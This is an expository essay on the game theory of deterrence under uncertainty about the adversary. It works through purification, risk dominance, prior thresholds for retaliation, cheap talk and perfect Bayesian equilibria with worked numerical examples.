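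Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, interpreted such odds without assuming that anyone chooses at random. Each player has a small private inclination toward one action or another and picks a definite action, which looks random only to those who don't know the inclination. According to Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem*, almost every mixed equilibrium of a game with known payoffs is the limit of pure equilibria in games with small private disturbances to the payoffs, as the disturbances shrink to zero. Game theorists call this purification. Morris (2008), in *Purification*, stresses that the players do not experience their choice as random.

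In the deterrence game, suppose the exposed type gets a bonus for attacking and the deterrer gets a bonus for retaliating. Each bonus is drawn independently and evenly from between −0.01 and 0.01, and each side sees only its own. Each side then attacks or retaliates only if its bonus is high enough. In the equilibrium near the old mixed one, the exposed type attacks only if its bonus is above about 0.00998, which happens with probability 0.00104, and the deterrer retaliates with probability 0.00101. As the largest possible bonus shrinks toward zero, both probabilities approach 0.001. The protected type always attacks, because its payoff from attacking exceeds its payoff from not attacking by 1, far more than any bonus.

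On this reading, the 1 in 1,000 describes an adversary's uncertainty about what the deterrer has already decided. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) applies the idea to games played in sequence, using similar disturbances to study what a player should infer from a move that the equilibrium ruled out. Deliberately leaving retaliation to chance is a different matter, and is one of the ways to make a threat credible.

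Purification explains the mixed equilibrium but does not make it a likely outcome. If the exposed type thinks the chance of retaliation is slightly above 1/1000, it holds back, and a deterrer that expects this will be firm. If it thinks the chance is slightly below that, it attacks, and a deterrer that expects this will bluff. Any small error therefore sends the players toward one of the other two equilibria, so the mixed one is better understood as the boundary between them.

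### Which equilibrium to expect

The deterrer prefers the firm equilibrium, which gives it −0.5 instead of −1. Both types of adversary prefer the bluffing one. No equilibrium is better for everyone, so the players cannot choose one by shared preference.

Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed another test, called risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer to play when each side is unsure what the other will do. In a game with two players and two actions each, the test multiplies the losses the two players would suffer by departing from an equilibrium alone, and picks the equilibrium with the larger product. The protected type always attacks, so the test applies to the deterrer and the exposed type. In the firm equilibrium the deterrer would lose 0.25 by switching and the exposed type 999, for a product of 249.75. In the bluffing equilibrium the deterrer would lose 249.75 and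 the exposed type 1, which gives the same product. The test ties because catastrophe is equally bad for both sides. If the exposed type lost only 500 in a catastrophe, the product for the firm equilibrium would fall to 124.75 and the test would favour bluffing. Risk dominance thus favours the equilibrium preferred by whichever side minds catastrophe less, which is also the intuition behind most advice about Chicken.

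The players also cannot work out what to do just by assuming that both are rational. Retaliating is rational for a deterrer that expects the exposed type to hold back, and attacking is rational for an exposed type that expects a bluff. If both hold these expectations, the deterrer retaliates, the exposed type attacks, and each loses 1,000. Equilibrium analysis excludes this outcome by assuming that the players' expectations are correct, without explaining how they came to be correct. In a first confrontation between two states that know little about each other, there may be no reason to think they are.

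The two sides could also misjudge each other without harm. Each takes the risky course only if it is more than 99.9 percent sure of what the other will do. An exposed adversary that sees even a 1 percent chance of retaliation holds back, and a deterrer that sees even a 1 percent chance of an attack by the exposed type bluffs. When both are this cautious, each gets 0. This outcome is peaceful but not an equilibrium, because either side would change its choice if it learned the other's.

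The expectations therefore have to come from outside the matrices, from a history of earlier crises, the deterrer's reputation, or what each side sees the other preparing. Announcing the threat is not enough, because a bluffing deterrer would make the same announcement. Ellsberg noted that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out hurts the threatener, and he listed ways to overcome this, including binding oneself irrevocably and appearing irrational. RAND's summary of the lecture ends by calling successful blackmail an art because payoffs and risks are subjective estimates. It helps the deterrer that the exposed type needs to believe only that the chance of retaliation is above 1 in 1,000. But the deterrer must also be confident that it has persuaded the exposed type, because if that type is at all likely to attack anyway, the deterrer does better by bluffing.

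### Why the prior drops out

The prior of 1/4 has had no part in deciding any of this. In the deterrer's comparison, p(1 − 1000x), p multiplies the whole expression. It affects how much the deterrer gains or loses by retaliating, but not whether it gains or loses. The adversary's choices do not involve p either, since each type knows what it is. The same three equilibria therefore exist at every prior above zero, and only the deterrer's payoffs change:

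| Deterrer's expected payoff | p = 1/100 | p = 1/4 | p = 9/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm equilibrium | −0.98 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Bluffing equilibrium | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mixed equilibrium | −0.99 | −0.75 | −0.10 |

If a deterrer expects the exposed type to hold back, it should be just as ready to retaliate when it thinks there is a 99 percent chance that its adversary is protected as when it thinks there is a 10 percent chance. The two sides could disagree about the prior without changing any of the equilibria, as long as the deterrer gives the exposed type some probability. The only exception is p = 0, where the deterrer is certain that it faces a protected adversary and is indifferent between retaliating and bluffing.

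This is a strange result for a game meant to show how uncertainty about the adversary affects deterrence. It arises because k, the cost of wasted retaliation, is 0 in these matrices. The protected matrix therefore cancels out of the comparison, and the deterrer can choose as if the exposed type were the only one, however unlikely that type is. When k is above zero, the protected matrix counts against retaliating, and the deterrer's choice depends on how likely the protected type is.

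## How the prior decides whether to retaliate

Suppose retaliating against a protected adversary leaves the deterrer k worse off than bluffing. The deterrer's payoff in that cell falls from −1 to −1 − k, and the rest of both matrices stays the same.

| Protected adversary, probability 1 − p | Adversary attacks | Adversary holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrer retaliates | −1 − k, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Deterrer bluffs | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

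Besides the spent weapons and lost allies mentioned earlier, k can include the danger of a wider war. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies how an alliance with jointly owned weapons should vote on retaliation, weighing the credibility of its threat against the risk that a mistaken strike leads to escalation. The mistake in that model is striking a state that did not attack, whereas here the deterrer strikes the right adversary but achieves nothing. In both cases, the harm from being ready to retaliate depends on who is on the other side.

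### The prior threshold

The adversary's payoffs are the same as before, so its behaviour follows the same rules. The protected type always attacks, and the exposed type holds back if the chance of retaliation is above 1 in 1,000. Only the deterrer's comparison needs reworking. With k = 0, retaliating beat bluffing by p(1 − 1000x), where x is the probability that the exposed type attacks. Retaliating now costs a further k whenever the adversary is protected, so the margin becomes

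p(1 − 1000x) − (1 − p)k.

Since p no longer multiplies everything, it can now decide whether the total is positive or negative.

Retaliating looks most attractive when the exposed type is certain to hold back. Setting x = 0 leaves p − (1 − p)k, which is zero or more when p is at least

p* = k / (1 + k).

Below this prior threshold, the deterrer prefers to bluff even if its threat would work perfectly on every exposed adversary.

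The deterrer's threshold has the same structure as the adversary's critical risk. In Aambø's model, an adversary attacks if the chance of retaliation is below B/(B + C), where B is its benefit from an unanswered attack and C is its cost if retaliation follows. The deterrer should be resolved to retaliate if the chance that the adversary is protected is below 1/(1 + k), where 1 is the gain from resolve against an exposed adversary and k is the loss against a protected one. Equivalently, the adversary must be more than k times as likely to be exposed as protected.

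### The same cost at two priors

Let k = 1, so that wasted retaliation gives the deterrer −2 instead of −1. The threshold p* is then 1/2.

If the exposed type holds back at p = 3/4, the deterrer expects 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.25 from retaliating and 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25 from bluffing. The deterrer therefore retaliates, which makes holding back the exposed type's best choice, so the firm equilibrium exists.

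At p = 1/4, the same calculation gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−2) = −1.25 for retaliating and −0.75 for bluffing, so the deterrer bluffs. An exposed adversary that expects a bluff attacks, and retaliating would then be far worse, at −251.5 against −1 for bluffing. In the only equilibrium, the deterrer bluffs and both types attack.

The players can reach this result by reasoning alone, which they could not do when k was 0. Attacking is dominant for the protected type. Once the deterrer knows this, it expects to do at least 0.5 better by bluffing than by retaliating, whatever the exposed type does. Once the exposed type knows that the deterrer will bluff, it attacks. Each step requires only that the players know the payoffs and the prior and trust one another to be rational. A reputation for toughness could tip the earlier game toward deterrence, but it cannot do so here, because an adversary that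 has followed this reasoning knows that retaliating would be against the deterrer's interest.

At p = 1/4, the adversary is three times as likely to be protected as exposed, so deterrence holds only if k is at most 1/3. Vonk's firm equilibrium, which the thesis reports for this prior, therefore survives only if the deterrer loses no more than a third as much from wasted retaliation as from the attack.

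### A map of the equilibria

| k | Deterrer's payoff from wasted retaliation | Prior threshold p* | Firm equilibrium at p = 1/4? | Firm equilibrium at p = 3/4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | −1.1 | 0.09 | Yes | Yes |
| 1/3 | −1.33 | 0.25 | Tie | Yes |
| 1 | −2 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| 3 | −4 | 0.75 | No | Tie |
| 9 | −10 | 0.9 | No | No |
| 999 | −1000 | 0.999 | No | No |

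The last row covers a state that is protected by missile defences and whose own weapons still work, so the deterrer's payoff in the disputed cell stays at −1000. The deterrer is then willing to retaliate only if it is at least 99.9 percent sure that its adversary is exposed. Vonk entered −1 in that cell instead, which lowers the threshold from 0.999 to 0.

For any k above zero, the prior falls into one of three regions:

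| Prior | Equilibria | Who attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Below p* | Bluffing only | Both types |
| Exactly p* | Bluffing, and a range in which the deterrer retaliates with any probability from 1/1000 to 1 | Both types when the deterrer bluffs; only the protected type in the range |
| Above p* | Firm, bluffing and mixed | Depends on the equilibrium |

At p*, a deterrer that expects the exposed type to hold back gets the same payoff from retaliating and bluffing. It can mix the two in any proportion, and the exposed type will still hold back as long as the chance of retaliation is at least 1 in 1,000. No real deterrer knows its prior precisely enough to be exactly at p*, but the tie matters because the attack rate jumps when p falls below that point. With k = 1 and play settling on the firm equilibrium whenever there is one, an adversary attacks 49 percent of the time at p = 0.51 and 100 percent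 of the time at p = 0.49.

A prior above the threshold makes deterrence possible but does not guarantee it. The bluffing equilibrium exists at every prior, because a deterrer that expects the exposed type to attack does not want a catastrophe. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* reports the same pattern in a different family of models with incomplete information. Those models always have an equilibrium in which nobody challenges the status quo, but they usually also have others in which deterrence can break down.

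The cost k also makes firmness more fragile where it survives. The deterrer stays firm only if it thinks the exposed type will attack with a probability below [1 − k(1 − p)/p]/1000. With k = 0, this limit was 1 in 1,000 at every prior. With k = 1 and p = 3/4, it is 1 in 1,500, and it shrinks to zero as p falls to the threshold p*. The exposed type attacks with this same probability in the mixed equilibrium, so the mixed and firm equilibria meet at p*.

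### How protection for some frees the rest

At p = 1/4 and k = 1, an exposed adversary attacks even though it knows it would still lose 1,000 if the deterrer retaliated. The deterrer cannot tell it from the protected adversaries, against whom retaliation would be wasted, so the deterrer's best response is not to retaliate. The possibility that some adversaries are immune therefore removes the deterrence of the others.

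The deterrer gains nothing from the switch. It prefers bluffing because −0.75 is better than −1.25, but it would get −0.75 only if the exposed type kept holding back. The exposed type anticipates the switch and attacks, so the deterrer gets −1. Both types of adversary get 1, the most either can get in this game.

In the firm equilibrium, the deterrer earns its 1 when the adversary is exposed, and in that case it never has to strike. It strikes only when the adversary is protected, so it loses k and changes nothing. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar division in a model where the defender can show its resolve through costly preparations. War occurs in that model only when a resolved defender meets a challenger that no threat could have deterred.

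The closest published parallel to the collapse comes from cyberwarfare. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several potential attackers and a defender that sees only a noisy signal of who struck. The defender wants to retaliate only against the guilty attacker. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any incident and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more too, although no attacker's payoff depends directly on what another does. One of the paper's examples is the Russian military agency GRU, which, according to American authorities, attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a prime suspect because of its earlier hacking. Baliga and colleagues suggest that North Korea may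 be so aggressive because it has no vulnerable technology sector to retaliate against, which would make it a protected type in the terms used here.

In Baliga and colleagues' model, the defender does not know who attacked, whereas the deterrer here knows that but not whether striking back would hurt. Their attackers also differ by degrees, so when one becomes more aggressive, the others' attack rates rise gradually, and the model has a single equilibrium. With only two types, as here, the change comes all at once. Their practical lesson still applies here. They object to planning deterrence one adversary at a time, as the 2018 American National Defense Strategy did by focusing on China and Russia, because how the defender treats one suspect affects what the others can get away with.

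This effect has two limits. First, it spreads only among adversaries that the deterrer cannot tell apart. A deterrer that knows one state has missile defences and another has none can use a different prior for each. Second, for deterrence to collapse, the exposed type must be more than 99.9 percent sure that the deterrer will bluff. An adversary with slight doubts about k or the deterrer's prior might still hold back, so full collapse depends on both sides using the same values for each.

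### What unused resolve is worth

The 1 in p* = k/(1 + k) is the payoff that the deterrer gets for being resolved when no attack comes. Earlier the analysis cast doubt on that number, which Chicken supplies and deterrence may not. Call it G. The deterrer's comparison becomes

p × [(1 − x)G − 999x] − (1 − p)k,

and the threshold becomes

p* = k / (G + k).

The threshold p* depends only on the ratio of k to G. With k = 1, p* is 0.5 at G = 1, 0.91 at G = 0.1 and 0.99 at G = 0.01.

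If G = 0, p* is 1, and any chance of a protected type ends deterrence, however small k is. When the exposed type holds back, the deterrer gets 0 whether or not it is resolved. When the protected type attacks, a resolved deterrer loses k. Resolve can therefore only lower the deterrer's payoff, so a deterrer whose resolve is unobservable will do without it. The exposed type anticipates this and attacks. A visible and irrevocable commitment made beforehand would change the problem, because the adversary would then respond to it.

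Many models set G = 0, including Zagare's games, which have a single status quo outcome. Deterrence can still work in these models because the defender decides after the challenge, and some defenders prefer fighting to conceding. Their threat rests on what they get from carrying it out, so it doesn't need a reward for resolve. Zagare calls a threat capable if it would leave its target worse off than the status quo, and shows that deterrence always fails without capability. The threat is not capable against the protected type, which does better by attacking a firm deterrer than by holding back. In the Bayesian game, doubt about whether a threat is capable can also make deterrence fail against adversaries the threat would certainly hurt.

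Baliga and colleagues use an equivalent threshold. Their defender gains y by retaliating against a guilty attacker and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only if the probability of guilt is at least 1 − y. Substituting y for G and 1 − y for k in k/(G + k) gives the same threshold. But their y is a benefit of striking, which they say can come from disrupting an attack in progress, building a reputation that prevents later attacks, or satisfying a wish for vengeance. None of these would justify a positive G in a game where the defender gets the benefit without striking. Some of them could lower k instead, because even a strike that does no damage might impress other adversaries who are watching.

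*Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) gives a similar condition for a monopolist that can fight firms entering its market. In the paper's limiting case, full deterrence occurs if and only if the cost of fighting is below a threshold, which rises with the value of deterrence to the monopolist. The condition here, solved for the cost, is k ≤ G × p/(1 − p). This threshold also rises with the value of deterrence, and with the share of adversaries that a threat can hurt.

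An analyst who wants to know whether a threat will hold therefore has to estimate G as carefully as k. G is much harder to observe, because governments record what strikes cost, but nobody records the value of having meant a threat that was never tested.

### What it is worth to learn the type

Suppose that intelligence reveals the adversary's type before the game, and that both sides know it has. If the adversary is protected, the deterrer bluffs, the adversary attacks, and the deterrer gets −1. If the adversary is exposed, the two play the original one-type game, which has several equilibria. If they settle on the deterrence equilibrium, the deterrer gets 1. At p = 1/4 its expected payoff is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5. Without the intelligence it was −1, so learning the type is worth 0.5. If they settle on the bluffing equilibrium instead, the deterrer gets −1 with or without the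 intelligence, so learning the type is worth 0.

With k = 1, and assuming that play settles on deterrence wherever it can, the value depends on the prior like this:

| Prior p | Deterrer's payoff without learning the type | Payoff after learning it publicly | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.49 | −1 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.51 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

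The gain from knowing the adversary's type depends on which side of the threshold the prior falls. Below the threshold, knowing the type lets the deterrer deter exposed adversaries again. Each of them then gives the deterrer 1 instead of −1, so the gain is 2p. Above the threshold, the threat already deters exposed adversaries, and knowing the type only saves the deterrer from losing k by retaliating against protected ones, so the gain is (1 − p)k. Intelligence is worth most when the prior is just below the threshold.

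Below the threshold, the knowledge must also be public to help the deterrer. If the deterrer secretly learns that its adversary is exposed, the adversary still expects a bluff and attacks. The deterrer's best reply is still to bluff, so its payoff stays at −1. Above the threshold, secret knowledge is as useful as public knowledge, because the exposed type already holds back and the deterrer can avoid wasted strikes. A deterrer below the threshold can't just declare that it knows, because one without intelligence has the same reason to say so, so it would have to show the evidence.

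Partial information can do harm. Suppose there are 100 adversaries at p = 3/4, so 75 are exposed and 25 are protected, and again k = 1. With no further information, the firm equilibrium gives the deterrer an average payoff of 0.25, and only the 25 protected adversaries attack. Now suppose both sides read an imperfect report that sorts the adversaries into two groups. The group marked "probably exposed" contains 63 exposed and 7 protected adversaries, and the group marked "doubtful" contains 12 exposed and 18 protected ones.

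In the first group, an adversary has a 0.9 chance of being exposed, so the threat still deters the exposed ones. In the doubtful group the chance is 0.4, below the threshold, so the deterrer bluffs and all 30 attack, including 12 that the threat used to deter. Attacks rise from 25 to 37. The deterrer's average payoff is (63 × 1 + 7 × (−2) + 30 × (−1))/100 = 0.19, down from 0.25 before the report. Baliga and colleagues found that in their model, too, a strictly more informative signal can leave a defender worse off if the defender cannot fix its response in advance.

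### Why an exposed adversary's word is worth little

Asking the adversary is less expensive than gathering intelligence, but the deterrer may not get a truthful answer, because a state often does better if others misjudge it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives this as the reason German leaders in 1914 did not ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

Here the exposed adversary would like to pass for a protected one. At p = 3/4 in the firm equilibrium, it holds back and gets −1. If it convinced the deterrer that it was protected, the deterrer would bluff, and the exposed adversary could attack and get 1. A protected adversary also wants the deterrer to believe it is protected, because it gets 0 when the deterrer retaliates and 1 when the deterrer bluffs. If the deterrer believed claims of protection, both types would make them, so the claims would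 carry no information and the deterrer would keep its prior of 3/4.

Fearon proves a result of this kind for a bargaining model in which one state makes an announcement before another decides how much territory to seize. If the announcement costs nothing and the second state does not choose at random, it seizes the same amount whatever the first state announces, and the risk of war is the same as it would be without the announcement.

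Such statements, which game theorists call cheap talk, can still be informative when different types want different responses. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that talk is sometimes credible but does not generally lead to efficient outcomes. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) gives an example in which a big power decides whether to attack a small one that may have weapons of mass destruction. Only the types of big power that would attack an unarmed country but not an armed one need to know what weapons the small power has. They send a tough message that leads to inspections, while types already set on attacking or on peace send a conciliatory one, so the small power learns something from the message. In the deterrence game, however, both types of adversary want the deterrer to bluff, so neither has a reason to say anything that would set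 it apart.

A protected state might demonstrate its missile defences in a public test that an exposed state could not imitate. At p = 3/4 it has a motive to do so, since being recognised as protected raises its payoff from 0 to 1. Once every protected adversary has shown its defences, the deterrer can infer that the rest are exposed. At p = 1/4 with k = 1, a protected adversary has no such motive, because the deterrer is already bluffing and the adversary already gets 1. A test would also cost money and might show the deterrer how to get past the defences, which Fearon notes is a reason states hide their strengths. So protected adversaries stay silent at exactly the priors where their silence spares exposed ones from retaliation.

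The number of exposed adversaries that can pass as protected depends on the same odds as before. With k = 1, the deterrer will bluff against a group that looks protected if exposed adversaries are a minority of it. At p = 3/4, 25 of every 100 adversaries are protected, so fewer than 25 exposed ones could hide among them. If all 75 exposed adversaries put up convincing decoys, the deterrer would again have reason to stay firm against everyone. At p = 1/4, all 25 exposed adversaries are hidden among the 75 protected ones and don't need decoys.

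Saddam Hussein's Iraq kept up a comparable doubt, though it feigned the power to hurt an invader rather than immunity from harm. Baliga and Sjöström cite accounts that Saddam told an inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove the doubt in public because that might embolden Iraq's enemies. They borrow the phrase "deterrence by doubt" for this. The doubt did not prevent the 2003 invasion, and their model allows for such failures because some big powers in it attack whatever they believe about the weapons.

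Their main result also gives a reason for caution about the value of learning the adversary's type. In their model, a small power that benefits from ambiguity has less reason to arm, and compulsory inspections can push it to build the weapons it had only pretended to have. The deterrence game gives exposed adversaries a similar incentive. At p = 1/4 and k = 1, an exposed adversary already gets 1, so real defences would not raise its payoff. If intelligence publicly revealed that it was exposed and deterrence took hold, its payoff would fall to −1, and becoming protected would raise it by 2, before subtracting the cost of the defences. Any exposed adversary that could acquire defences at a cost below 2 would do so, and the deterrer's payoff against it would return to −1.

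## When retaliation is decided after the attack

In the games so far, the deterrer decided whether to retaliate without seeing what the adversary did. Governments usually make that decision only after an attack. With this timing, the deterrer no longer gets a payoff for resolve itself when no attack comes, and it can learn something about the adversary's type when one does.

### A threat that nobody would carry out

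Suppose first that the deterrer knows its adversary is exposed. If the adversary holds back, both get 0. If it attacks, the payoffs are Vonk's. Each side gets −1000 if the deterrer retaliates. If the deterrer doesn't retaliate, it gets −1 and the adversary gets 1.

This game still has a Nash equilibrium in which the deterrer plans to retaliate and the adversary holds back. Attacking would lower the adversary's payoff from 0 to −1000, and the deterrer's plan does not lower its own payoff because no attack comes. But if an attack did come, the deterrer would get −1000 by retaliating and −1 by not retaliating, so it would not retaliate. The threat is therefore empty, and an adversary that works this out attacks.

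A Nash equilibrium can include empty threats because it doesn't require rational choices at decision points the players never reach. Reinhard Selten closed this gap by requiring a rational choice at every decision point. Zagare similarly defines a credible threat as one that the threatener would find it rational to carry out. Vonk's threat against an exposed adversary is capable, since it would hurt its target, but it is not credible.

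Classical deterrence theory has the same problem, which Zagare's *Game Theory, Diplomatic History and Security Studies* shows with a two-move game. State A can challenge the status quo, and State B can then concede or fight. If war is the worst outcome for both, a rational B would concede, and A, expecting this, challenges. A theorist therefore cannot conclude that deterrence works while assuming both that states are rational and that war is the worst outcome for everyone.

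Zagare and Kilgour (2000) open their discussion in *Credibility and deterrence* with Richard Nixon's remark that "a rational deterrent cannot be based on irrational responses." They object to theories in which states simply bind themselves to act irrationally, and instead study deterrers that would prefer to carry out the threat.

### What an attack reveals

Selten's requirement is not enough when there are two types of adversary. The deterrer sees the attack but not whether the attacker is exposed, so its decision point covers two positions in the game tree and no subgame begins there. Its best choice depends on how likely it thinks each position is.

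Game theorists therefore use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of a plan for every type of every player and a belief for every point at which a player chooses. In a 2017 lecture on escalation between states, Slantchev gives two conditions for it. Plans must be sequentially rational, meaning that each is a best response at every such point, given the player's beliefs there. Beliefs must be consistent with the plans, meaning that players use Bayes' rule, wherever it applies, to derive them from the prior and from what each type does.

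Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior, the probability of a type once the player has taken an observation into account. Let x again be the probability that an exposed adversary attacks, and suppose that protected adversaries always attack. Then

posterior probability of exposure after an attack = px / (px + 1 − p).

The numerator is the chance that the adversary is exposed and attacks. The denominator is the chance of an attack by either type.

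Suppose p = 1/4 and exposed adversaries attack a tenth of the time. Of 1,000 adversaries, 250 are exposed and 25 of those attack, while all 750 protected ones attack. Exposed adversaries therefore make 25 of the 775 attacks, so an attack lowers the deterrer's probability that retaliation would hurt the adversary from 25 percent to a posterior of 25/775, or about 3 percent.

Protected adversaries always attack, so an attack can never raise the probability that the adversary is exposed. It lowers that probability whenever exposed adversaries sometimes hold back. If exposed adversaries never attack, an attack proves that the adversary is protected. If they always attack, an attack leaves the probability at its prior value.

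The better the threat works on exposed adversaries, the more confident the deterrer can be that anyone who attacks is protected, and the less reason it has to retaliate.

With Vonk's payoffs, deterrence fails even without this effect. Retaliating against an exposed attacker leaves the deterrer 999 worse off than doing nothing, and retaliating against a protected one gains it nothing. If there is any chance that the attacker is exposed, the deterrer does not retaliate, so both types can attack and get a payoff of 1.

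The published numbers do allow a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the threat of retaliation deters exposed adversaries. Since k = 0, a deterrer that is certain its attacker is protected gets −1 whether or not it retaliates, so it is willing to retaliate. If exposed adversaries expect this and hold back, only protected adversaries attack, and the deterrer's certainty is justified. But it carries out its threat only because it is sure that retaliation will not affect the attacker or the deterrer's payoff. The equilibrium disappears if k is even slightly above zero, or if exposed adversaries occasionally attack by mistake.

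### A deterrer with something to gain

Retaliation is credible only if the deterrer does better by punishing an exposed attacker than by letting the attack pass. Let this gain be b = 2. It could come from the benefits of striking described earlier, such as stopping an attack in progress. The deterrer must also be able to strike without starting the war that ruins both sides, so it differs from Vonk's. As before, the deterrer loses k = 1 if it retaliates against a protected attacker.

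| | Exposed adversary | Protected adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary holds back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Adversary attacks, deterrer does not retaliate | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Adversary attacks, deterrer retaliates | 1, −1000 | −2, 1 |

The deterrer's payoff comes first in each cell. The protected attacker now keeps its gain of 1 even when the deterrer strikes back, instead of getting 0 as in Vonk's matrices, so attacking is always strictly better for it than holding back.

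The deterrer gets 1 from punishing an exposed attacker and 0 if no attack comes, so it would prefer such an attack to none. This fails one of the checks suggested earlier for deterrence matrices, but it does not affect the solution, because the deterrer chooses only after an attack and the probabilities below depend only on the ratio of k to b. With b = 0.8 and k = 0.4, the probabilities would be the same and the deterrer would prefer no attack.

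If the posterior probability of exposure is m, retaliating changes the deterrer's payoff by mb − (1 − m)k. This is zero or more if

m ≥ k / (b + k) = 1/3.

The formula resembles the prior threshold of the simultaneous game, but here the deterrer compares it with the posterior.

At p = 3/4, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the deterrer always retaliated, exposed adversaries would not attack, so every attacker would be protected and the deterrer would do better not to retaliate. If it never retaliated, all exposed adversaries would attack, the posterior would be 3/4, and the deterrer would do better to retaliate.

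The equilibrium is therefore mixed. An exposed adversary expects 1 − 1001r from attacking, where r is the chance of retaliation, and 0 from holding back. It is indifferent when r = 1/1001. The deterrer is indifferent when the posterior is exactly 1/3, which requires

x = (1 − p)k / (pb) = (0.25 × 1) / (0.75 × 2) = 1/6.

Suppose there are 600 adversaries, of whom 450 are exposed to retaliation and 150 are protected from it. In equilibrium, all 150 protected adversaries attack, and so do 75 of the exposed ones. A third of the 225 attackers are therefore exposed, which is the share that makes the deterrer indifferent between retaliating and not. The deterrer retaliates against 1 attack in 1,001, and its average payoff is −0.375.

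The simultaneous game at the same prior had a firm equilibrium in which no exposed adversary attacked. In that game, the deterrer earned a payoff from being resolved even when nobody attacked. When retaliation is decided after the attack, the deterrer gains only by striking an exposed attacker, so it would never have a reason to strike unless a few exposed adversaries attacked.

At p = 1/4, the posterior stays below 1/3 even if every exposed adversary attacks. The deterrer never retaliates, so both types attack and the deterrer gets −1. Retaliation would be credible at this prior only if b were at least three times k.

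| Prior p | Chance that an exposed adversary attacks | Posterior after an attack | Chance of retaliation | Share of all adversaries that attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/1001 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/1001 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 1/18 | 1/3 | 1/1001 | 15% |

As p falls toward 1/3, the attack rate climbs smoothly to 100 percent, whereas in the simultaneous game it jumped at the threshold.

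More destructive retaliation does not help this deterrer. If an exposed adversary lost 10 from retaliation instead of 1,000, the deterrer would strike back after 1 attack in 11 instead of 1 in 1,001, and one exposed adversary in six would still attack at p = 3/4. Using other models, Zagare similarly finds that above a certain cost of conflict, raising it further does not make deterrence more likely to succeed, and so favours a minimum deterrent over an arsenal built for overkill.

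The deterrer also benefits from learning from the attack. Suppose that at p = 3/4 it acted only on its prior. Since 3/4 is above 1/3, it would always retaliate, and no exposed adversary would attack. Every retaliatory strike would then hit a protected adversary, and the deterrer would average −0.5, worse than its equilibrium payoff of −0.375.

### The same structure in an escalation game

Slantchev solves a game with different payoffs but a similar pattern. A challenger, either tough or weak, decides whether to escalate a dispute, and the defender then resists or concedes. If the defender resists, a weak challenger backs down and a tough one goes to war. The tough challenger corresponds to the protected adversary, because resistance does not make it back down.

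Resisting a weak challenger gives the defender 10 instead of −10, so b = 20. Resisting a tough one gives it −15 instead of −10, so k = 5. The threshold k/(b + k) is therefore 1/5, and the defender resists only if it thinks there is at least a 20 percent chance that the challenger is weak. Slantchev states the same threshold as an 80 percent chance that the challenger is tough.

If half of all challengers are tough, a weak one escalates with probability (0.5 × 5)/(0.5 × 20) = 1/4. The defender resists half the time, because a weak challenger gains 10 if the defender concedes and loses 10 if it resists, so it is indifferent only at even odds. War breaks out when a tough challenger meets resistance, which happens in a quarter of all cases. If the defender knew the challenger's type, there would be no war, because it would concede to a tough challenger and a weak one would not escalate.

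The risk of war rises with the share of challengers that are tough, reaching nearly 40 percent when that share is just under 80 percent. Above 80 percent the risk falls to zero, because the defender concedes to every challenger. Slantchev observes that a defender can end up at war because it is optimistic about its opponent, while a pessimistic defender can keep the peace, although on the challenger's terms.

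War is much more common here than retaliation is in the deterrence game because the weak challenger has less to lose than the exposed adversary, which risks losing 1,000 to gain 1.

### Beliefs about an attack that should never happen

If no type attacks in equilibrium, an attack has probability zero, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium then allows the deterrer to hold any belief about the adversary's type after an attack.

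Giving a protected attacker a payoff of 1 when it suffers retaliation rules out an equilibrium in which peace depends on a belief that is never tested. Suppose the payoff were 0, as in Vonk's matrix, and the deterrer always retaliated. A protected adversary would get 0 whether or not it attacked, so it might as well hold back. Exposed adversaries would certainly hold back. The deterrer would never see an attack, so it could believe that any attacker would probably be exposed, which would make retaliation its best response.

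This belief is strange because an exposed adversary loses 1,000 by attacking a firm deterrer, while a protected one loses nothing, so a surprise attack should suggest that the adversary is protected. Slantchev calls relying on such a belief "threatening with beliefs" and argues that it is no more credible than an empty threat to act. Game theorists have proposed stricter definitions that rule out such equilibria, but Slantchev says it is still an open question what a player should believe after a zero-probability event.

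### When the deterrer's resolve is the hidden type

Uncertainty can also run the other way, with the adversary unsure whether the deterrer would retaliate. Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Rudimentary Asymmetric Deterrence Game*, analyse this case with the Hard and Soft defenders introduced earlier. The defender chooses between conceding and fighting only after a challenge. They order the payoffs as follows, from best to worst:

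- Challenger: winning, status quo, conflict
- Hard defender: status quo, conflict, conceding
- Soft defender: status quo, conceding, conflict

Both types of defender like the status quo best. If challenged, the Hard defender fights and the Soft one concedes in every equilibrium. The defender need not infer anything from the attack, because its best response does not depend on the challenger's private information.

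The challenger compares the certain status quo with a gamble. Let h be the probability that the defender is Hard, and write W for the challenger's payoff from winning, S for the status quo and C for conflict. It attacks if hC + (1 − h)W is greater than S, which means that h is below

(W − S) / (W − C).

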